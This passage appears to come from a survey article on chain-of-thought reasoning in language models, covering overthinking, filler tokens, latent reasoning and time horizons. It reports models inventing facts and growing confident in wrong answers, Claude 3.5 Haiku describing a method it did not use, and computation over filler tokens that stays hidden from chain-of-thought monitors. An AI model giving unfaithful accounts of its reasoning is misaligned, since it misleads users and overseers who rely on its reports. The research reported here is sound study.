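Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length of the filler mattered, and thinking mode alone does not explain the result. Past about 2,000 tokens, however, more filler lowered the scores on SimpleQA-Verified. In one case, when the model answered directly, it gave the wrong year for the engineer Mary Engle Pennington's entry into a hall of fame. It gave the right year after a reasoning chain that contained no relevant facts, and also after the filler.

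Dots had not improved LaMDA's accuracy in 2022. But Gemini-2.5-Flash is a reasoning model, and its training may have taught it to use the forward passes that long chains provide, regardless of what the text contains.

When the model had many attempts per question, filler text did much worse than real reasoning, so the content of the chain matters too. Chains for these questions rarely contain deductions, but they often mention related facts. On the question about Nepal, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" when it responded directly, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right answer, Birendra.

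Gekhman and colleagues tested this by extracting the facts from each chain, removing any that stated the answer, and giving the rest to the model with thinking off. The model did much better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. When asked for the tenth king, for example, it answered correctly if given the first nine but named the seventh if given filler. When the researchers replaced the chain with the list of facts and left thinking on, EntityQuestions scores matched those of full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

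The filter removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but the correct name could still appear in the list in another context. Part of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the name rather than the facts around it.

Reasoning models do not seem to make full use of their reasoning to recall facts by default. Ma and Hewitt found that telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, but did not improve its mathematics. Training on mathematics and code rewards chains that calculate, which may prepare a model poorly for recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt improved recall by training the model on fact questions.

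### Invented facts and false confidence

Recalling facts during reasoning can help a model answer a question, but the model can also make up false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check every fact in the reasoning chains. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

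Much of that gap exists because obscure questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Among chains for the same question, those with false facts were still less often right, but the gap was smaller. On SimpleQA-Verified, keeping only chains whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

Longer reasoning makes the problem worse in many models. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions and varied how long the models reasoned. Most of the prompts told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", so the researchers could count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

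Accuracy hardly changed for most models when they reasoned more. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy was almost the same. Gemini 2.5 did improve by over six points on SimpleQA when its token budget rose from 256 to 1,024, because the smaller budgets often cut it off before it had finished.

Wrong answers, however, became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, their share rose by over 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. The increase came from questions the models had previously declined to answer, which accounted for 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's new errors on SimpleQA. Grok-3 mini and a small DeepSeek model made fewer errors with longer reasoning, mostly because they declined to answer more often.

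A model can become more confident in a guess as it reasons. Asked when a scientist received an honour, GPT-OSS-20B wrote in one chain that it was "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that the wrong answer first appears 46% of the way through a chain at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because chains are several times longer at high effort, so the same number of words is a smaller percentage of the chain.

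Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why thinking cannot replace knowledge. Suppose the answer *A* to a question is equally likely to be any of *m* options, and *I* is the information about *A*, in bits, that training left in the model. Whatever the model writes comes from its own parameters and the question, so no amount of writing can increase *I*. By a standard result called Fano's inequality,

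chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*

If the question is a stranger's birthday, *m* is 365 and log₂ *m* is about 8.5. A model that learned nothing about the birthday has *I* = 0 and must be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. (Plain guessing is wrong over 99% of the time, so the bound is a loose one.)

The theorem is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' result. If a model has stored a fact but cannot easily recall it, *I* is high and reasoning may help. Zhao and colleagues also note that turning thinking on can be worthwhile, and that the gains level off as thinking gets longer.

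DeepSeek-V4-Pro does not fit that pattern. On SimpleQA-Verified, it gained only 1.2 points at the middle setting and another 11.7 at the highest. *DeepSeek-V4* reports only how often the model was right, not whether it recalled more facts or declined fewer questions, or how many extra errors came with the gain.

Extra reasoning helps when the model can get the information it is missing. On questions that require hard-to-find documents, GPT-5 mini with a search tool improved its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% as it reasoned longer, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

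### Tasks that are hard to put into words

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they have to explain their thinking. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used six of these tasks to test whether a chain of thought also makes models do worse.

In one task, models saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them. People pick up such patterns without being able to state them. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it wrote steps (guessing gives 50%). Writing steps also lowered accuracy by 8.0 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and 8.8 for Llama 3.1 70B, but did not significantly change it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

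The paper's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, is the gap between GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) and OpenAI's o1-preview (57.7%) on a sample of the questions. The two models differ in more than their use of step-by-step reasoning, so GPT-4o's own loss of 23 points when reasoning step by step is a cleaner measure of the effect.

In another task, models were shown a face and had to pick out the same person from five pictures that all fit the same verbal description, so details like "brown hair" could not tell them apart. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of all six models tested, including GPT-4o (from 64.0% to 51.2%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 97.8% to 94.8%).

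The clearest evidence for one cause of harm comes from a task in which models learned labels for ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback, over as many as 15 rounds. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could simply look up the earlier feedback. Answering directly, GPT-4o learned all ten labels in 2.9 rounds on average. With steps, it needed 12.5, and often did not learn them all. It kept proposing a general rule and stayed at about eight out of ten. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers firmly told it to match licence plates, which shows that the steps had led the model to a worse method but had not removed its ability to learn the labels.

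On the other three tasks, reasoning in steps did not consistently lower models' accuracy. One task was to judge whether two statements contradict each other, which people do worse after trying to explain the statements. On one set of these pairs, steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94%. Steps mostly helped models choose the best of four flats from long lists of features, because a model can reread the lists while a person has to remember them. They made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water.

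Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected trouble, so their results are weak evidence of how often steps do harm. They also drew 50 comparisons at random, 100,000 times, from a set of 378 from Sprague and colleagues. No draw had an average loss as large as the one in their own tasks, so large losses were rare among ordinary benchmarks.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the six tasks on the models of 2026, but smaller losses still turn up in newer ones:

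- *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of handling the individual characters of a text, found that Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt contained one example. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks that it had nearly mastered. The paper suggests that chains make the format of the answer less regular, in which case some of the losses are errors of form.
- *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense riddles, found that thinking helped when a model had to look past the literal meaning of a remark. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right and the model argued itself out of it.
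- *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) tested models on judging the feeling expressed in a text. Thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when the model had to choose among many fine-grained emotions. On simpler labels, it lowered the score in 36% to 57% of comparisons.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Early reasoning models wrote far too much about easy problems. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Chen, Xu and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3. It gave 13 solutions, using methods including a counting analogy, subtraction, binary and Roman numerals. The first solution was correct and took 39 of the response's 901 tokens. On average, reasoning models spent about 20 times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models.

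When QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 reached a correct answer on three sets of mathematics problems, its first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. Both models offered more solutions on easier problems. A likely cause is that training rewarded correct final answers with little or no penalty for length, so checking an easy problem again could only help.

Giving several solutions to an easy question wastes time and money, but it did not lower accuracy in these tests. On the easiest set, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.1%, compared with 95.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, which gives one solution. Chen and colleagues used further training to cut QwQ's output on MATH-500 by 48.6% without changing its accuracy. Developers have since addressed the problem with effort settings and penalties for length.

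In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can reach a right answer and then lose it by reasoning further. They stopped chains after each step and made the model answer from what it had written so far, working mostly with small models that read images. On a set of questions about diagrams, VL-Rethinker scored 82.4% with no chain, 83.6% with its full chain, and 90.7% if it was stopped at the first point where it would have answered correctly.

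Only someone who already knows the answer can stop the model at that point. The 90.7% also includes answers that were right by luck, since a model that wavers between two options will at some point choose the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter more on multiple-choice questions, yet models lost right answers more often on open-ended ones, in 24% of cases compared with 11%. They found the same effect in text-only models on AIME and GPQA. So some chains do lose correct answers, but better stopping could recover at most the seven-point gap.

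### Accuracy that falls as reasoning lengthens

Each added step is another chance to make an error. If every step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 10 steps is correct 90% of the time and a chain of 100 steps 37% of the time. Very short chains fail because each step has to do too much. Accuracy should therefore rise with length at first and then fall. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) credits this explanation to Wu and colleagues, who also found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. The best length also depends on the problem. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), extra reasoning began to do harm at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

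Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. One prompt combines the statement that you have an apple and an orange with irrelevant statements about probabilities and the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without reasoning and 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. Its reasoning included attempts to use every number in the prompt.

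OpenAI's o3 resisted these distractions but had trouble with questions that looked like famous puzzles. One began like the birthday paradox, with a room full of people, and then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is 1, but models recognised the puzzle and started on its well-known solution. Adding irrelevant sentences made o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

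In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted little, and its predictions got worse. Including a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

The researchers varied length in two ways. In some tests they set the reasoning budget, so a fall in accuracy shows that longer reasoning did harm. In others they let the model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter chains with its longer ones. DeepSeek-R1's largest drop, from 70% to 30% on the fruit question with five distractions, appeared only in the second kind of test. It does not prove that longer reasoning did harm, because a chain may be long because the model has already made a mistake. The same caution applies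 to logic puzzles about who lives where, on which all the main models did worse in their longer chains but gave mixed results when the researchers set the budget.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant sentences added. The decline occurs only when a question is easy to answer at a glance and includes material that invites a wrong approach. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) supports this. Thinking raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 9.9 points on plain questions and by about 9 when the prompt contained irrelevant information, but by only 2 to 3 when the information was misleading. Thinking raised the accuracy of another model, Hunyuan, by 13 points, but lowered it when the prompt contained two misleading passages.

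There seems to be no published repeat of Gema and colleagues' tasks on current models either. On standard benchmarks, 2026 models usually score as well or better with longer reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, did better at its highest reasoning setting than at its middle one on every knowledge, mathematics and programming test that DeepSeek reports. But the problem Gema and colleagues found never appeared on those benchmarks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers a more relevant test, using questions about what other people believe or intend. It found that reasoning models failed more often when they reasoned at length, and that capping their reasoning tokens reduced the failures.

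### Deciding when to answer directly

Answering a mathematics problem without steps can lower accuracy by 50 points, while unneeded steps usually lower it by a few points or not at all. If steps gain 50 points on questions that need calculation and lose 3 on all others, they raise overall accuracy as long as more than about one question in 18 needs calculation. For a general-purpose assistant that gets mixed questions, it makes sense to leave reasoning on unless speed or price matters more than accuracy.

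The case for direct answers is stronger when a system does one narrow job thousands of times, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative or matching pictures. The developer can test the system with and without step-by-step reasoning on a few hundred examples with known answers. Guessing from how difficult the job feels is unreliable, since reasoning helped with fine-grained emotions but often didn't help with simple labels. The direct version also needs to actually skip the reasoning, and the Wharton tests showed that reasoning models tend to keep reasoning when a prompt merely tells them not to.

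For factual questions, the useful choice is often between longer reasoning and a search tool. Moderate reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact, but once it has nothing more to recall, reasoning longer mainly produces confident errors. With longer reasoning, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 15 points while its accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the harm to anyone who prefers "I don't know" to a false answer.

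Letting the model decide whether to reason is appealing but difficult. *When2Think* (2026) trained a model to do this and tested it on 1,300 MMLU-Pro questions from 13 disciplines. The trained model was more accurate than the original by about 3 to 5 points, depending on question difficulty. Outside mathematics, however, it still chose to reason on at least 97% of the questions on average, even the easy ones.

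## What models can work out without writing steps

The more a model can work out in one forward pass, the less accuracy it loses by answering directly. In 2022, models could often do little more than a single operation this way, but this ability has grown quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of the school word problems in one benchmark without writing any steps ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought). Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that never appears as text. Researchers study it by tracing what happens between a model's layers and by setting problems that the model has to answer at once.

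### Two routes to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, gets from a prompt to its next token. People can't interpret the numbers that pass between its layers, so the researchers trained a more readable model to stand in for the feed-forward parts. This stand-in consists of millions of features, many of which activate in response to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6. For each prompt, the researchers mapped which features activated which others. They checked the map by strengthening or suppressing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

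For the sum 36 + 59, the map showed two parallel paths. On one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activated a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The two paths can run at the same time because neither carries a digit. They therefore need fewer layers than the school method, in which the tens can't be finished until the carry from the units is known. The last-digit feature also became active outside written sums, when the model predicted the year of a journal article from the journal's volume number, which takes the same kind of addition.

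When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, then carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition as separate skills, which is one reason to doubt that written reasoning is always faithful.

A rough estimate and a last digit are not enough to solve the pen problem, 17 × 24. The product must end in 8 because 7 × 4 = 28, but an estimate of about 400 fits both 398 and 408. The model would need a much closer estimate or another way to find the middle digit.

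### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". On the map, the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these features activated another that favours the word "Austin".

A model could also have learned from its training text that "Dallas" and "capital" often go with "Austin", without going through Texas. The map did show such a direct link alongside the two-step route. To test whether the Texas step mattered, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". It answered "Atlanta" when given features for the state of Georgia and "Constantinople" when given features for the Byzantine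 Empire. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate result that the model never wrote.

Lindsey and colleagues found that their maps gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in model reproduces the original imperfectly. The two examples show that latent reasoning happens, but they do not show how common it is.

### Knowing two facts without combining them

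A model that can answer two questions correctly may still fail a question that combines them. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions that join two facts, such as the calling code of the country where a celebrity was born, and on each fact separately. When a model answered both separate questions correctly, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. Larger models answered more of the separate questions correctly, but this error rate hardly fell.

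A model can also answer such questions correctly without working out the intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it gives the right answer without using 1984 or the Olympics. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. On the remaining questions, the best models combined facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the unwritten intermediate result was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year.

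In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts about fictional people, so that no earlier text could have linked the first item in a question to its answer. With a chain of thought, the models answered two-step questions about these people well. Without one, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one from their earlier training.

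The order of the layers may be part of the reason. Information only moves up through the layers, so within one pass the model has to recall Texas in lower layers than those where it recalls the state's capital. A fact that appears in thousands of texts may be available at several depths, while a new fact learned in a short period of extra training may be available at only one. If both new facts are stored in the same layers, the model recalls the first too late to use it to look up the second. Writing "Texas" down removes this difficulty because the model can then look up the capital in a new pass.

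### Tesla's age and the state flower of Nebraska

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions that combine real facts in ways training text rarely does. One asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-step question asks for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, and the 37th state was Nebraska, whose flower is the goldenrod. A model that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score under 5%.

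Greenblatt tested each model with and without filler tokens, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Two facts | Two facts, filler | Three facts | Three facts, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored at best 9.7% on questions that required two facts and 3.9% on those that required three. No model did much better than guessing on questions that required four. Claude Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5, so progress is uneven even within one company.

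The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. The scores may still be too high if the model occasionally reasoned without the software reporting it, or too low if the unusual setup hurt its performance.

Models do much better without written steps when they can recall each fact independently than when they must work out one fact before looking up the next. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and proposed two test questions for 2026. The easier one is to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one is to name the element whose atomic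 number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time, while Opus 4.5 never did.

Greenblatt then wrote many questions of both types. On sums of two facts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. When they also had to name the element with that atomic number, they scored 36.0% and 7.3%. This extra step lowered accuracy far more than the second fact did. A model can recall the two numbers at the same time, but it has to add them before it can find the element.

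A lack of layers does not fully explain the failures on longer chains. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. It could follow the chain when it only had to match text in a table, but recalling each fact from its parameters was harder, perhaps because recall uses more layers than matching.

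### Half of the problems, without any working

Greenblatt's most detailed test of direct answers, from December 2025, used 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS (a contest for American middle schools), about 250 from Hungarian high-school competitions, and about 40 from a recent Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

Greenblatt avoided the best-known sets because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised them. It correctly answered 80% to 90% of older AIME and similar problems without writing any steps, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. If it had been working out the answers, its accuracy should have been lower on harder problems. On the 907 problems he used, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose. He thought most of these had probably appeared in the training text, but usually without the answer close by.

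Each prompt began with ten other problems and their answers, with no working shown. Greenblatt also began the model's reply with "Answer:". Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems this way, and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised the model's score from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had the same effect. The gain is small, but if filler made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than once in two million such tests. The kind of filler mattered little. The model scored 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of dummy Latin.

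The prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, so the gain might have come from this explanation rather than the tokens. One reader suggested telling the model instead that the tokens were a distraction, meant to give it space to forget the problem. Greenblatt tried changes to the wording and found that they made almost no difference, so the gain came from the tokens themselves.

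Filler produced only about an eighth of the accuracy gain from a full chain of thought. It may help mainly with arithmetic, since many of the problems involve a lot of it and filler helped more on a separate set of pure arithmetic problems. Too much filler often lowered accuracy again. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the first of the tested models to benefit measurably. Repeating the problem helped weaker models more reliably than counting did.

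GPT-6 Astra gains more from filler. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on 897 competition problems that appear to be nearly all of Greenblatt's set. The prompt told the model to begin its reply with the final answer, and it used no reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 replies across the tests. Astra scored 77.1% without filler. Counting to 10 added 2.1 points, to 100 added 9.5, and to 500 added 12.4, after which the gain levelled off. Counting to 500 therefore raised its score to about 89.5% without written steps, close to what Opus 4.5 needed thousands of reasoning tokens to reach a year earlier.

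Filler did not help on every task. On GPQA Diamond, counting to 500 raised Astra's score by 3.7 points from an already high 89.4%. On a small set of numerical-answer questions about strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered accuracy by 14 points.

### Why meaningless tokens can help

A filler token carries no information about the problem, but the model still runs it through every layer. At each filler position, attention can bring in information from the question, and the feed-forward layers can process it. The model can then combine the results at the position where the answer begins. Three hundred filler tokens give the model 300 more positions where it can compute in parallel.

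Filler tokens do not give the model more layers. Because the experimenter chooses the filler in advance, it cannot carry anything the model has computed back to the first layer, as a written result can. Greenblatt put the filler into the prompt, so the model did not have to write it.

A model could find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in sequence or in parallel. In repeated division, each step depends on the one before, so extra positions help little. The model could instead test a different candidate at each position, with one checking whether 2 divides both numbers, another checking 3, and so on up to 462. The answer position would then pick the largest candidate that worked, which is 21. This method takes far more work in total but very few sequential steps.

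Filler also makes up for a limitation of attention, which gives the model access only to earlier text. When the model processes the first words of a problem, it can't use the words that come later. Filler tokens come after the whole problem, so the model can use all of it when processing them. The same is true of a second copy of the problem, which may be why repeating the problem works about as well as adding filler.

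Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that filler tokens, such as repeated dots, cannot take a transformer beyond TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, because they only make the input longer. They can still help with problems within TC⁰, because a real model has a limited number of positions and each can perform only a limited amount of computation.

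### Training a model to use dots

Filler dots did not help LaMDA in 2022, and Pfau and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler. In one of those studies, GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks and not at all on others. These failures could have meant either that transformers cannot use filler or that these models had not learned to.

Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on a puzzle. The model receives a list of two-digit codes and must determine whether any three add up to 00 when each digit position is added separately and tens are ignored. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits, which leaves 00.

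A layer of attention compares tokens in pairs, so it is poorly suited to questions about triples. Dots can help because each one can process a pair. In one layer, a dot adds the pair's two codes. In the next, it searches for a third code that brings the total to 00. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found one.

With dots, the model learned to solve the puzzle every time. Models that had to answer immediately did poorly, even with five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to 12 codes. Dots are therefore useful to a transformer that has learned to use them.

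Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. The successful ones trained on a mixture of sequences with dots and sequences with a written chain that listed the sums of the pairs in a fixed order. None of these sums depends on another, so the model could learn to compute them all at once at the positions of the dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried chains more like human reasoning, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Models trained on those did not learn to use the dots effectively.

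In a second puzzle, the last token of the input gave the rule for decoding all the codes before it, so the model had already passed the codes when it reached the rule. Repeating the codes after the rule, with dots in between, let the model decode them the second time with 94% accuracy. Ordinary questions that follow a long document pose the same difficulty.

Pfau and colleagues thought the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, because ordinary text consists mostly of steps that build on each other. They did not rule out a benefit for larger models. Models from Claude 3 Opus onwards do benefit from filler, without any known training on puzzles like these, and nobody has shown how they learned to use it.

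Developers can also train a model with a special token for this purpose. In *Think before you speak* (2024), Goyal, Ji and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with such "pause tokens" and delayed its answer until after the last pause. The model improved on eight of nine tasks, but by only about one point on GSM8K. The pauses worked best when training included them from the start.

### Reading what happens at the dots

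Researchers can learn a good deal about how a model reached its answer from the numbers inside it, but nothing from the text of filler tokens, which looks the same whatever the model is computing. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined two large models whose parameters anyone can download, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they recalled facts, combined numbers and manipulated strings of text over filler tokens.

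One experiment tested whether the models use the filler positions. As a model reads a text, it stores data from each position for use in processing later tokens. The researchers replaced the data stored at the filler positions for one question with the data from a second question. The model then gave the answer to the second question, so information that determined the answer had passed through the filler.

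Another method takes the model's final step, which converts its internal numbers into token probabilities, and applies it to the intermediate layers. This shows which token each layer is closest to producing. Recalled facts appeared in early layers, and the result of combining them appeared only in late layers.

The researchers also built a procedure that recovers the intermediate values from the model's internal numbers alone, without training or seeing the correct values. It recovered 80% to 95% of them, according to the best of the language models that judged the results. These tasks have clear intermediate values, such as a number or a name, and the method is less certain to work on a long plan or an argument. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the leading closed models.

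### How to measure the growth

Once a model gets nearly every problem right, its percentage score no longer shows how much it has improved. Researchers therefore also measure how long a problem can be before the model starts to fail, where length is the time a person would need to solve it. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

To estimate it, researchers collect problems of many lengths, record whether the model solves each one, and fit a curve. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve can take the form

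chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *b* that best match the successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the horizon. The value of *b* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as problems get longer.

Greenblatt fitted such a curve to his competition problems in December 2025. He had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for AIME, rather than timing people. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes when the problem was repeated. Across earlier models, the horizon had doubled roughly every nine months. Filler or repeats made the horizon about 1.3 times as long in models able to use them.

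Growth has since been much faster. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured horizons of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, also on competition mathematics. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken more than two years. The institute cautions that the figure for Astra may be too high because some of the problems may have been in the training data. A memorised answer to a long problem would count as a success and raise the horizon.

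*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and found that the usual method no longer worked. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and few tasks were long enough to show where it fails. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the curve was nearly flat, with a horizon of 2.5 hours.

To correct for this, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems that take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to 19 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the typical estimate was 43 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that nothing in the data supports a score of zero on the longer tasks. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail at much longer ones.

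The corrected curve still fits poorly. With *h* at 18.7 minutes and *b* at 0.554, it gives Astra a 26% chance on a two-hour problem, although the imaginary two-hour problems were all counted as failures. The horizon for 80% success changes less, from 1 minute without the imaginary tasks to 1.5 minutes with them. So even if Astra can solve half of all 19-minute problems without writing steps, it is reliable only on problems that take a person a minute or two.

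Averages over so many tasks also hide large differences between them. Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics, just over a minute on chess puzzles and 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle in which each entry restricts the others. The mathematics figure is close to the AI Security Institute's, but contamination could have raised both. Memorised answers to competition problems cannot explain all of the progress, since Astra also followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake.

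OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks without reasoning than earlier models could. These include tasks where it must answer immediately with a number, so it cannot work through the problem in its reply. But OpenAI also easily found mathematics problems for which Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens.

### Better prediction, better direct answers

Part of the growth seems to come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this:

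perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave each one a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' progress. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and published some of the company's figures.

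OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after this first stage reason better without a chain of thought. draganover (2026) gathers evidence for the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and calls on all the leading companies to publish both figures.

Models with lower perplexity are plausibly better at answering without written steps because people often write down results without the working. If a text describes the boxes, the broken pens and the three shops and then states that each shop got 133, a model can predict "133" only by working it out in one pass. Lowering perplexity further means predicting more such tokens correctly. The link does not prove that lower perplexity causes the improvement, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger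 and trained on more text.

OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve direct answers. GPT-6 Astra may be an example. draganover cites a press report that it is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once before producing the next. Looping would give Astra more sequential steps per token, which filler cannot do. The theorems by He and colleagues would still apply if the number of loops is fixed.

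## Training the steps into the model

Models have become better at answering without written steps mostly as a side effect of ordinary training. Some researchers pursue this deliberately, because written steps take time and cost money. One approach trains the model to do the work of those steps in a single forward pass. Others run the model's layers more times before it writes anything, which adds sequential computation but leaves no written steps to read.

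### Removing the steps a few at a time

Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use a scratchpad and trained them to answer directly, but the scratchpad training brought no significant benefit. Deng, Choi and Shieber had much more success in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) by removing the steps gradually.

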